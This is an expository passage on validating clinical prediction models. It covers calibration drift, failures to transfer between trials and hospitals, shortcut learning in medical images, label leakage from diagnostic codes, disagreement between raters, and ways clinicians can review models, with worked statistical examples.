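The definition of the outcome can explain part of such a result. Abdelqader and colleagues note that developers may identify sepsis from billing codes, surveillance criteria, doctors' notes or treatments, and each choice leads to a different model. A hospital that tests the model against its own definition may therefore find a lower AUC than the developer did, even in similar patients. The lower AUC is still the relevant one for the hospital's doctors, who have to act on the alerts. The 2021 test covered one centre and the version in use there at the time, so it doesn't show how the model performed in the other hospitals.

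### Predicted risks change more than rankings

When a model is used in a new hospital, its calibration usually worsens more than its discrimination. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting in-hospital deaths from covid-19 that researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its AUC averaged 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval (the range expected for a further cohort) of 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to expected deaths averaged 0.65, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. In a new hospital, the model might therefore predict anywhere from about half as many deaths as occur to about four times as many.

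A model's predicted risks can also become less accurate in one place over time, even if its AUC holds steady. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, its average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% because surgeons were operating on patients with more risk factors, but actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have noticed that the model was now predicting almost three times as many deaths as occurred.

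### Five trials of schizophrenia treatment

Moving a model between hospitals usually changes many things at once. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) limited these changes by using five international trials that compared antipsychotic drugs with placebo in people with schizophrenia. All five trials used the same symptom scale, measured outcomes after four weeks and collected similar information at the start. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode of illness, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. The trials had four-week results for 1,513 patients in total, with 99 to 481 patients per trial.

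The models had to predict remission, meaning that a patient's core symptoms were mild or absent at four weeks. They had 217 predictors, which included symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and treatment. The algorithm was the elastic net, a penalised regression closely related to the lasso. Chekroud and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.50 for a model that guesses. They tested the models in four ways:

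| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Significantly better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the patients used for fitting | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation within a trial, repeated 10 times | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Fitted to one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Fitted to four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

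Pooling four trials gave the algorithm more patients and a wider variety of them, but it did no better than fitting to one. The pattern was the same with random forests and with other definitions of improvement. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018) reports the same pattern in an earlier analysis of five trials, which used a different outcome and 125 predictors. Apparent accuracy reached 100% in one of those trials, while models fitted to four trials scored between 49% and 59% on the fifth.

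The paper's abstract contrasts high accuracy within a trial with chance-level results outside it. The high accuracy, 0.72, is apparent performance. Cross-validation within the same trial gave 0.60, and testing in other trials gave 0.54. Two-thirds of the fall therefore occurred before any model was tested in another trial, and the change of trial accounts for at most the remaining 0.06. It may account for less, because Chekroud and colleagues chose the best of 400 combinations of penalties with the same cross-validation that produced the 0.60, which could have inflated that figure.

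A score of 0.60 is only 0.10 better than guessing, so a loss of 0.06 removed most of the models' predictive ability. Cross-validation had correctly shown that the models were weak, but it could not show that they would be nearly useless in the next trial.

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the patients differed too much, since people with schizophrenia can be at very different stages of illness. They found little support for this, because models did not transfer reliably even between the most similar trials. The three pairs of trials where transfer succeeded all involved adults, but the results were not consistent under other definitions of improvement.

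Their second explanation is that the trials lacked the right data. Stress, housing and social support may affect recovery, but none of the predictors shared across the trials covered them. More patients might also have helped. The third explanation is that outcomes depend on context, such as how a trial recruits people or what its treatment protocol allows. These features are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model fitted to that trial cannot learn their effect.

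### Too many predictors?

*Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2025) proposed that the useful signals may have been lost among chance patterns because there were 217 predictors and so few patients. This explanation doesn't require any difference between the trials.

To test this, they pooled patients from 18 trials and drew the training and test sets at random, so that both contained the same mix of trials. With 33 predictors, mainly individual items of the symptom scale, the elastic net had an average balanced accuracy of 0.58. When they added 184 simulated predictors unrelated to remission, for a total of 217, the average fell to 0.54. For random forests, adding 104 useless predictors lowered the average from 0.61 to 0.53. Adding useless predictors thus reproduced the failure that Chekroud and colleagues saw between trials,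 in data where differences between trials could not be the cause.

Hieronymus and colleagues also combined five algorithms and fitted them to the 33 real predictors. Balanced accuracy was 0.60 with 384 training patients and 0.63 with 4,384. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers tuned the algorithms on all 18 trials and chose the predictors partly because they looked promising in preliminary analyses. Balanced accuracy was 0.68 on three further trials, a more convincing test because those trials played no part in fitting or tuning.

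That last result is also an imperfect test of transfer. The three trials had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, which may have made remission easier to predict. The models may also rely on the trivial fact that a patient who starts just above the cut-off for remission doesn't have to improve much to cross it. Hieronymus and colleagues consider even 0.68 far from clinically useful, and they don't rule out that trial differences contributed to the original failure.

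Other psychiatric models have transferred with moderate success. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) describes models fitted to 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis. For remission after three months, balanced accuracy was 62% to 69% within the cohorts and 64% to 66% when each model predicted outcomes in the other cohort. In depression, *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications* (2021) reports that models performed as well in another country at predicting remission but less well at predicting response to treatment.

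The five-trial study is therefore strong evidence against trusting a model trained on hundreds of predictors from a few hundred patients, but much weaker evidence that treatment outcomes in schizophrenia depend too much on context to predict.

### Shortcuts that work in only one place

A model can also fail at a new hospital because it has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Medical images contain many possible shortcuts because scanners, positioning and labels leave traces in them. Blood tests can create shortcuts too, as in the earlier example of the two hospitals with different CRP assays.

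The classic demonstration that performance can fall at new hospitals is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018). A neural network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC for pneumonia of 0.93 on new images from those two sources, but 0.82 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and about 1% of the NIH ones, so ranking the combined images by source alone gave an AUC of 0.86. A neural network could also tell the two sources apart almost perfectly, which means the pneumonia model could have used the source as a shortcut.

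Shortcuts were even easier to learn in early covid-19 research, because many teams took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021) that models trained on such data relied on features such as text printed on the image and the patient's position. The models seemed accurate on held-out images from the same collections but did much worse on images from other hospitals.

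Researchers can sometimes measure how much a model relies on shortcuts without data from a second hospital. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When its developers compared patients with and without a fracture who were alike in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. That drop doesn't show a fault, because age and falls affect the risk of a fracture. When they also matched patients on hospital processes, including the scanner model and how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, the AUC dropped to 0.52, which is little better than chance.

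*Artificial intelligence approaches for schizophrenia prediction and its biomarkers* (2026), a review, cites classifiers of brain images that were 73% accurate within institutions and 55% accurate on other institutions' data. A fall this large is consistent with shortcuts, but ordinary overfitting or a different mix of patients could also cause it. To identify the cause, researchers need a check such as the matching in the hip study.

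External validation reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. If doctors everywhere use portable scanners for the sickest patients, a model that detects portable scanners will score well in every hospital, but it will fail when a hospital starts using them for everyone.

### How rarely anyone looks

Most models are never externally validated. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (2025), Arshi, Cowley and colleagues took a random sample of 109 articles from 1995 to 2020 that developed regression models, and searched for every later study that cited them, up to early 2022. Other studies had externally validated the models from 18 articles (17%), or 25 (23%) if validations in the original articles are included. The estimated chance that a later study would validate a model was 13% within five years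 and 16% within ten, so a model that isn't validated early will probably remain unvalidated.

Validation articles are also spread very unevenly across models. One model had 25, while the median among validated models was two. Models whose developers published a usable formula, score or chart were about four times as likely to be validated later. This is only an association, but it makes sense, because other researchers can't test a model that its article doesn't fully describe.

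Studies of whether a model helps patients were even rarer. Only one of the 109 articles led to any. Two uncontrolled studies followed it, six and eight years later, and both reported benefits.

Some models have been used in clinics without external validation or impact studies. Arshi and colleagues asked the developers whether their models were in use and received answers about 34. Half of these were or had been in clinical use, typically at five sites. Only four of those 17 models had been externally validated, and none had an impact study. Developers of successful models may have been more willing to answer, so the true share in use is probably below half. The survey covers only regression models, but the share externally validated (24%) is close to the 27% that Saelmans and colleagues found for implemented models.

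In cancer research, external validation is more common, but developers usually do it themselves. A 2026 review examined 287 oncology prediction studies published in June and July 2023, of which 89 (31%) included an external validation. Only three studies validated an existing model without developing a new one. In 32 of the 89, the "external" patients came from splitting a dataset by date or place. One study reported a sample size calculation, and 57 assessed calibration. In 31 of the studies, the data came from several centres or other clusters, but none examined whether performance varied between clusters.

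### What one more validation can tell

Even a good external validation result may be a poor guide to a model's performance at the next hospital. *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence, from an analysis of 1,603 external validations of 469 cardiovascular disease models.

One of these models, CRUSADE, predicts bleeding in patients with a certain kind of heart attack. Its first external validation gave an AUC of 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.87. After eight more validations, the average AUC was 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.76, entirely below the first one. The prediction interval for the next hospital ran from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.89, which is very good. A hospital therefore could not have counted on an AUC of at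 least 0.77, the lower limit from the first validation.

The first confidence interval was misleading because it covered only the chance involved in testing a limited number of patients in one setting. It did not allow for real differences between settings, which statisticians describe by their standard deviation, τ. If s is the standard error of the average AUC over all validations so far, the 95% prediction interval for a new setting is

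average AUC ± 1.96 × √(s² + τ²)

More validations make s smaller, but they don't change τ. Van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated that τ averages about 0.055 across the 469 models. With a τ of 0.05, the margin would still be 1.96 × 0.05, or about 0.10, even with unlimited validations.

To see how quickly the margin approaches that limit, suppose each validation of the leak model includes 500 patients, 100 of whom have a leak. If the AUC is about 0.80, each estimate of it has a standard error of 0.028 from the sampling of test patients alone.

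| External validations | Margin for the AUC in the next hospital |
|---|---|
| 1 | ± 0.15 |
| 5 | ± 0.11 |
| 20 | ± 0.10 |
| Unlimited | ± 0.10 |

After one validation, the predicted range for a model's performance at the next hospital is 0.65 to 0.95, even though the confidence interval from that validation would be only 0.75 to 0.85. Validations after the fifth hardly improve this prediction.

These margins assume that the team knows τ. A team with few validations cannot estimate τ from its own results, and the usual methods then tend to give an interval that is much too narrow. Half of the 469 models had only one validation, and in that case these methods in effect set τ to zero. Van Leeuwen and colleagues instead start from the values of τ seen across all the models and adjust them to the model being assessed. When they hid one validation and predicted it from the others, their 95% intervals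 contained the hidden result nearly 95% of the time.

The estimate of τ may not apply to every field, because all the models concern heart and vascular disease and were published between 1990 and 2015. The performance of image-based models could vary more between hospitals if the models rely on shortcuts, or less if hospitals standardise their scans.

Some of the variation is also harmless, since a model's AUC drops in a more uniform group of patients even if its predicted risks are correct. The size of this effect is uncertain. In one set of 104 cardiovascular models, the median AUC was 0.76 in development and 0.64 in data from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar patients. Adjusting for the narrower range of patients raised the median to 0.68, so Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall to it. van Leeuwen and colleagues, discussing the same research, put the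 share at about half.

### One validation, many, or one's own

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever simply "validated", because patients differ between places, hospitals measure predictors and outcomes differently, and all of these change over time. A favourable result shows only that the model performed well in one setting during one period. They also question whether journals should require every development study to include an external validation, since a team can meet the requirement by reporting whichever dataset gave a good result.

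One objection is that no model can ever meet this standard, so hospitals cannot use it to decide whether to adopt one. Van Calster and colleagues partly accept this, writing that good results from tens of varied locations would be important and reassuring, though not a guarantee. They want researchers to measure how much performance varies, and they recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model. Dropping the journals' requirement might also have a drawback they do not discuss. Independent validations are so rare that the validation in the original article is often the only one a model will get.

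Youssef and colleagues take the argument for local testing further in their 2023 commentary, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. On this view, a hospital needs to know whether a model works on its own patients now, and should repeat the test as patients, equipment and treatment change. EuroSCORE's growing overprediction is a good reason to repeat the test.

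In *A validated model for early prediction of group A streptococcal aetiology*, Katz, Suijker and colleagues (2026) present a model that predicts whether a severe soft-tissue infection is caused by the bacterium group A streptococcus. They developed it on 409 patients from five Scandinavian hospitals, where its AUC was 0.828 in internal validation. In 208 patients from Dutch hospitals, the unchanged model had an AUC of 0.727. After they adjusted it with 30% of the Dutch data, the AUC was 0.758.

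The two Dutch intervals, 0.672 to 0.783 for the published model and 0.696 to 0.821 for the locally adjusted one, overlap so much that the gain from adjustment is uncertain. The article's abstract reports only the adjusted model's 0.758 as the external validation result. A hospital that installs the published model should expect something closer to 0.727.

The main difficulty with local tests is that a hospital may have too few patients. Suppose the second hospital performs 200 bowel operations a year and 8% of them lead to a leak. It would need more than six years to collect 100 leaks, the usual minimum for a validation, and by then its patients and surgeons would have changed. Local testing also happens after a hospital has chosen a model, so it can't help with that choice. If doctors act on the predictions, later tests become harder to interpret, because successful treatment makes correct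 warnings look like false alarms.

In *Targeted validation* (2022), Sperrin and colleagues argue that researchers should first state a model's intended population and setting, then test it on data that represent them. Validation in another population, chosen because the data were available, may be irrelevant. If the development data already represent the intended population, a careful internal validation on a large dataset may be enough.

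Rockenschaub and colleagues agree that the data should match the intended use. In their example, a model meant for Germany should do well across a range of German hospitals, and a poor result in a country with fewer resources would not count against its use in Germany. But they note that few developers intend a model only for the hospital where they built it. The survey by Arshi and colleagues supports this, since a quarter of the models in use had spread to 347 sites or more. A model first meant for a narrow set of hospitals may later be used outside them.

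Broad testing can expose fragile models before any hospital depends on them. In a 2024 interview with PsychiatryOnline, Chekroud compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, because doctors know that many drugs that look promising at that stage will fail later. Kennedy, in *Predictive Models for Personalized Medicine Have Limited Generalizability*, quotes him as wanting a model to succeed in at least two different settings before anyone gets excited. According to van Leeuwen and colleagues' figures, two settings are enough to catch some bad models but far too few to predict how a model will perform in the next one. A model can also perform well on average across many hospitals but fail in the one that wants to use it.

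The proposals conflict less than their titles suggest, because a hospital can combine outside and local evidence. Suppose five external validations of the size above give the leak model an average AUC of 0.80, and τ is 0.05. Before any local test, the expected AUC in a similar new hospital is 0.80, with a standard error of 0.056. The hospital then tests 100 of its own patients, 20 of them with a leak, and finds an AUC of 0.70, with a standard error of 0.07. Weighting each figure by one over its squared standard error gives

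(0.80/0.056² + 0.70/0.07²) / (1/0.056² + 1/0.07²) = 0.76

With so few local patients, the outside evidence should get more weight than the hospital's own result. If the hospital had tested 500 patients, 100 of them with a leak, and again found 0.70, the local standard error would be about 0.03 and the combined estimate would be 0.72. This calculation applies only if the hospital is similar to those in the earlier validations. If it uses a different CRP assay or defines leaks differently, the outside evidence should get less weight, and a small local test may be the best information the hospital has.

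## What clinician review adds to a validation

Cross-validation and external validation both compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes. If the records are wrong, or the model needs information that doctors won't have in time, both tests can give excellent results for a useless model. Finding these faults takes someone who knows how the records were made, usually a clinician.

"Clinician review" can mean any of five tasks:

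| Task | What clinicians see | What they produce | A fault this can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking definitions and timing | The outcome definition and the list of predictors | Corrections, and predictors to remove | A predictor that doctors learn only after the outcome |
| Labelling cases | Records or images, without the model's predictions | A label for each case, and a measure of agreement | An outcome on which experts disagree |
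| Auditing errors and explanations | Wrong predictions, and what influenced the model | A list of sound and unsound influences | A correct prediction made for a dangerous reason |
| Rating outputs blind | Recommendations, without their source | Objections per case | Advice that clinicians would not follow |
| Serving as a comparison group | The same cases as the model | Their own predictions | A model that is no better than the doctors |

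### Outcome definitions and the timing of predictors

Suppose the surgical team had identified leaks from billing codes instead of surgeons' notes. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that coders typically assign these codes after discharge, for reimbursement. A code may be missing, or it may record a diagnosis that doctors considered and then ruled out. Several codes can also describe the same disease, so deciding which ones count as a leak takes clinical knowledge. A poor choice affects the labels of both training and test patients, so the model can score well on the test while predicting something other than leaks.

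An outcome definition that suits one study can mislead when reused for another purpose. *Real‑World Clinical Characterization of Major Depressive Disorder and Treatment‑Resistant Depression* (Zeeuws, Bernagie and colleagues, 2026) describes patients using records from two Belgian hospitals. European regulators define treatment-resistant depression as an inadequate response to at least two antidepressants, each given at an adequate dose for long enough. The records did not reliably show why patients had changed drugs, so the researchers counted patients as resistant if they started a third antidepressant or if their notes mentioned treatment resistance. This group included 524 of 1,147 patients (46%), though some may have changed drugs because of side effects. The study only described the patients, but a model trained on the same outcome would partly predict who tolerates antidepressants badly.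 A psychiatrist could spot this problem by reading the definition, before anyone fitted a model.

A clinician can also check when each predictor becomes known. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters. The study predicted deaths in hospital using only the diagnostic codes from the same admission, across 422,534 admissions. The test set contained later admissions of patients who were not in the training set, so the split was sound. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.976. Its strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, and the hospital finalised all its codes only after discharge. The codes revealed the outcome in both the training and test sets, so no other split would have exposed the fault.

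Ramadan and colleagues then examined 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used this database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's diagnostic codes, although the documentation for both databases warns against it. The count does not show how much this inflated each result, since some codes describe conditions, such as diabetes, that doctors already knew about.

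Clinicians need help from people who know the hospital's computer systems to check whether a model's inputs were available at the time of prediction. For example, some datasets flag a diagnosis as "present on admission", which seems to show that doctors knew of it in time, but coders add the flag after they have assigned the diagnosis code. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to fix the moment of prediction in advance and use only data that the record system had stored by then.

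### When clinicians disagree about the label

Some outcomes are not in the record until a clinician judges whether they occurred. Suppose two surgeons read the same 200 scans and decide which show a leak. Each calls 40 scans (20%) positive, and they agree on 170 (85%).

They would agree on many scans by chance alone. If they decided independently at these rates, both would say "leak" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of scans and "no leak" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieve:

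κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, both surgeons see a leak in 25 scans, and each also sees a leak in 15 scans that the other considers clear. They agree on fewer than half of the 55 scans in which at least one of them sees a leak.

Kappa depends on how common the positive label is. With the same 85% agreement, kappa would be 0.70 if each surgeon called half the scans positive, and 0.17 if each called 10% positive. A paper should therefore report the counts as well as kappa.

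On the scale used in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), a kappa of 0.53 would be weak. The study examined how such disagreements affect models. Eleven intensive care consultants in Glasgow had each rated the same 60 patient records on a five-point severity scale, using six variables such as heart rate and drug doses. The researchers fitted a separate model to each consultant's ratings and applied all 11 models to 2,600 records from another database. The average kappa between two models was 0.255, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Sixty records are few for five categories, so the fitting may have magnified small differences between the consultants. Even so, a team that relied on one consultant's ratings would have built a noticeably different model if it had chosen another consultant.

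Teams often settle disagreements by majority vote. In this study, majority voting consistently gave worse models than the best alternative. Models were usually better when the consensus included only consultants whose ratings an algorithm could reproduce well. But this method would also include a consultant who consistently applied the same wrong rule.

Label errors also distort the measured performance of a finished model. Suppose 40 of 200 patients really have a leak, and a surgeon misses 10 of them and wrongly labels 10 others as having one. The labels are 90% correct, so a perfect model would have a measured accuracy of only 90%. If the surgeon's errors are unrelated to the model's predictions for patients with the same true outcome, the effect on the AUC is

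measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of labelled leaks that are not leaks, here 10/40, and b is the share of patients labelled clear who have one, here 10/160. A true AUC of 0.90 then appears as 0.78.

Errors that the model shares with the surgeon, by contrast, make the model look more accurate than it is. If the surgeon tends to miss leaks in patients with a low CRP, a model trained on those labels will also give such patients a low risk, and the shared mistakes will be scored as correct. A model that copied the surgeon exactly would score 100%, although 10% of its answers would be wrong. Cross-validation cannot reveal this if the same surgeon labelled every fold. A second surgeon who labels the cases without seeing the first one's labels can at least show how uncertain the labels are.

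### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested machine learning for predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

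The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than those without asthma. If doctors had used a model with this rule to decide whom to send home, they would have withheld the treatment that had lowered these patients' death rate. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

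Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 predictors. Their model adds up a separate curve for each predictor and a few for pairs of predictors, so a doctor can inspect each one. Its AUC in 4,352 held-out patients was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

Resampling could not have revealed this mistake, because the held-out patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so the prediction was right for them. It would also be right at any other hospital that treated asthma the same way. The mistake lies in using the prediction to decide who needs hospital care, and the data contain nothing about that use.

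A doctor can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing the asthma curve. The repair may lower the AUC in past patients, so a team that judged its models by AUC alone could choose the dangerous, unrepaired model.

The curves also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients got earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape because the dataset contained no values between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently coded both normal and missing heart rates as zero.

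Experts can also find a reason for a pattern that arose only by chance. The predicted risk rose slightly at age 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or insurance. It rose again at 86, and they suggest that doctors may treat the very old differently, or that the model may be wrong. These are hypotheses to test on other data. The explanation for asthma was stronger because it rested on knowledge of where hospitals had sent asthma patients.

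### Auditing image classifiers

A neural network that analyses photographs has no such curves to inspect. Developers often instead use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. These maps are little help when the prediction depends on a colour or texture spread across the whole image.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) reports a more thorough audit of five classifiers, two of them smartphone apps, on the task of telling melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it. It had three steps:

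1. For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative model to make small changes to a skin image. This gave pairs of similar images, one that the classifier rated benign and one that it rated malignant.
2. Two dermatologists independently recorded how the images in each pair differed. The pairs came in random order, and the dermatologists were blinded.
3. The researchers counted, over thousands of images, which features differed and in which direction.

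Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and dermatologists look for it too. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, texture and pinkness. A pink tint across a whole image probably comes from the lighting or the camera. To check the effect of pinkness, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 images. When images were pinker, one classifier, DeepDerm, made more benign predictions and another, Scanoma, made more malignant ones. This experiment is the more convincing evidence because it did not depend on what the dermatologists noticed.

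An audit can also separate understandable errors from strange ones. Scanoma raised a false alarm over a lesion with dark, irregular pigment, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have biopsied it. It raised another false alarm partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. Both count equally as false positives when accuracy is calculated, but only the second shows a problem the developers should fix.

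The audit does not measure how many patients would get a wrong result, or explain why a classifier came to rely on a feature. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author, suggests that a training set may by chance have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain only some of the findings, because in images taken through a dermatologist's magnifier, hair was usually associated with benign predictions.

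Plausible reasoning is also weak evidence of accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues note that Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more like melanoma, yet other classifiers were more accurate. If two surgeons find a model's explanations plausible, they have learned that its reasoning resembles their own, and both may contain the same errors.

Clinicians may value explanations more than statistical tests. In *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging*, Chouvarda, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 30 technical and 19 clinical researchers in European projects. Among the clinical researchers, 84% named explainable models as a reason for trust. For datasets of under 200 patients, they most often chose a single split into training and test data, while just over half of the technical researchers chose k-fold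 cross-validation. Seven of the 19 clinical researchers never tested models on external data. The survey is small, but it gives a reason not to treat clinicians' approval as a check on the statistics.

### One strict rater among four

Clinicians can also rate a model's outputs directly, for example by marking each recommendation as right or wrong. The result then depends heavily on who does the rating.

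Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, tested language models on triage, referral and diagnosis in 2,000 emergency cases. The records did not show which specialist each patient should have seen, so the researchers had one of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produce the reference answers. Four clinicians then checked answers for 400 of the cases:

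| Clinician | Cases | Rated fully correct | Rated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 200 | 94% | 0% |
| 2 | First 200 | 82% | 9.15% |
| 3 | Other 200 | 82% | 1.02% |
| 4 | Other 200 | 69% | 1.02% |

The article reports an overall error rate of 2.63% and calls it "exceptionally low". But on the same cases, clinician 1 found no errors and clinician 2 rejected about one answer in 11, so a study with only one of them would have found the model either error-free or fairly unreliable. The article attributes the gap to clinician 2 rating more strictly. It does not report that anyone adjudicated the disputed answers, so it is unclear which clinician was more accurate. The clinicians also saw the model's answers without first writing down their own, which may have made them more willing to accept the model's.

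The result of a clinician review can also depend on the rule for combining raters. The same model judged whether predicted diagnoses matched the recorded ones, and pairs of clinicians checked those judgements. The judgements counted as correct 96% of the time if one clinician's agreement was enough, and 71% if both had to agree.

### A blinded comparison in primary care

In a better design, raters compare the model with an alternative without knowing which is which. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* (Streiffer, Press and colleagues, 2026) used this design for a neural network that predicts, from a patient's records and symptoms, which diagnoses a primary care clinician would enter and which tests, scans and referrals the clinician would order. The researchers used 707,598 visits by people aged 65 or over in one American health system.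 They also made a second version, trained further on visits to 25 clinicians whom colleagues had recommended as good diagnosticians.

Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 randomly assigned visits from a later year. For each visit they saw one list of diagnoses and orders, chosen at random from those produced by the general model, the second version or the clinician who had seen the patient. They did not know the source. They marked every item they disagreed with and added anything missing, and the researchers counted these objections. A data error removed one visit, leaving 799.

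| | General model | Second version | Actual clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections to diagnoses, median per visit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Objections to orders, median per visit | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Extra objections to diagnoses, mean (90% interval) | 0.31 (0.09 to 0.53) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.53) | – |
| Extra objections to orders, mean (90% interval) | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.6) | 1.4 (1.2 to 1.7) | – |

The researchers had defined a model as equivalent to the clinicians if the whole interval for the difference lay within one objection per visit. Both versions met this standard for diagnoses and failed it for orders. The models suggested more orders than the clinicians had placed, which gave reviewers more to object to, but reviewers also rejected a larger share of the models' orders.

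The models counted as equivalent to the clinicians, but they did slightly worse on diagnoses, with about one extra objection in every three visits. The intervals for that difference exclude zero. The equivalence margin of one was rather generous, because the typical list had only four diagnoses.

The third group, the diagnoses of real clinicians, is the most useful part of the design. Reviewers typically had one objection to these diagnoses too, so without them a reader might have blamed the model for disagreements that are normal among doctors. Random allocation also means that strict and lenient reviewers affect all three sources about equally.

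The study still measures agreement with clinicians. A model trained to imitate clinicians will tend to miss what they miss, and Streiffer and colleagues give delirium, heart failure and depression as examples of conditions that doctors often overlook in older people. Reviewers who overlook the same conditions would not object when the model misses them. The researchers therefore want further tests against diagnoses settled by experts and against patients' later outcomes.

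### What a small review can establish

Suppose a surgeon checks 50 randomly chosen predictions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^50. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

so the review is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. A quick approximation for the upper limit is three divided by the number of cases.

| Cases checked, no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible |
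|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The upper limit is higher for patients with a leak, who matter most. If ten of the 50 patients had a leak and the model flagged all ten, it could still miss up to 26% of leaks. The calculation also assumes that the surgeon notices every error. If the surgeon notices only 70%, the limit for 50 cases rises from 5.8% to 8.3%. If the developers chose the 50 cases as good illustrations, the review provides almost no evidence about the error rate.

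More cases cannot make up for too few reviewers. In the triage study, having the most lenient clinician review another 200 cases would not have revealed that a colleague would reject 9% of the answers.

A small review is better for finding faults than for measurement. One doctor looking at one curve was enough to question the asthma rule, because that error affected every patient with asthma. To find an error that affects one patient in a hundred, reviewers would need to check hundreds of cases.

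### Clinicians as a comparison group

Clinicians can also make their own predictions for the same patients, to test whether the model adds anything to their judgement. Suppose surgeons examine 200 patients two days after surgery, and 40 of the 200 have a leak. The surgeons flag 40 patients, and 22 of these have a leak. The team also flags the 40 patients with the highest predicted risks, so that the two groups are the same size, and 26 of these have a leak. The model found nine leaks that the surgeons missed and missed five that they found. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 42% of the time, so the study has not shown that the model is better.

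*Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* (Santos and Amorim-Lopes, 2025) reviews 56 cancer-care studies, published from 2018 to 2022, that both tested a model on external data and assessed its clinical usefulness. The studies involved 499 clinicians, about nine per study, and 12 existing clinical tools. Some compared the model with clinicians working alone, and others compared clinicians with and without its help. Overall, clinicians did better with the models' help, and the models did better than the standard tools.

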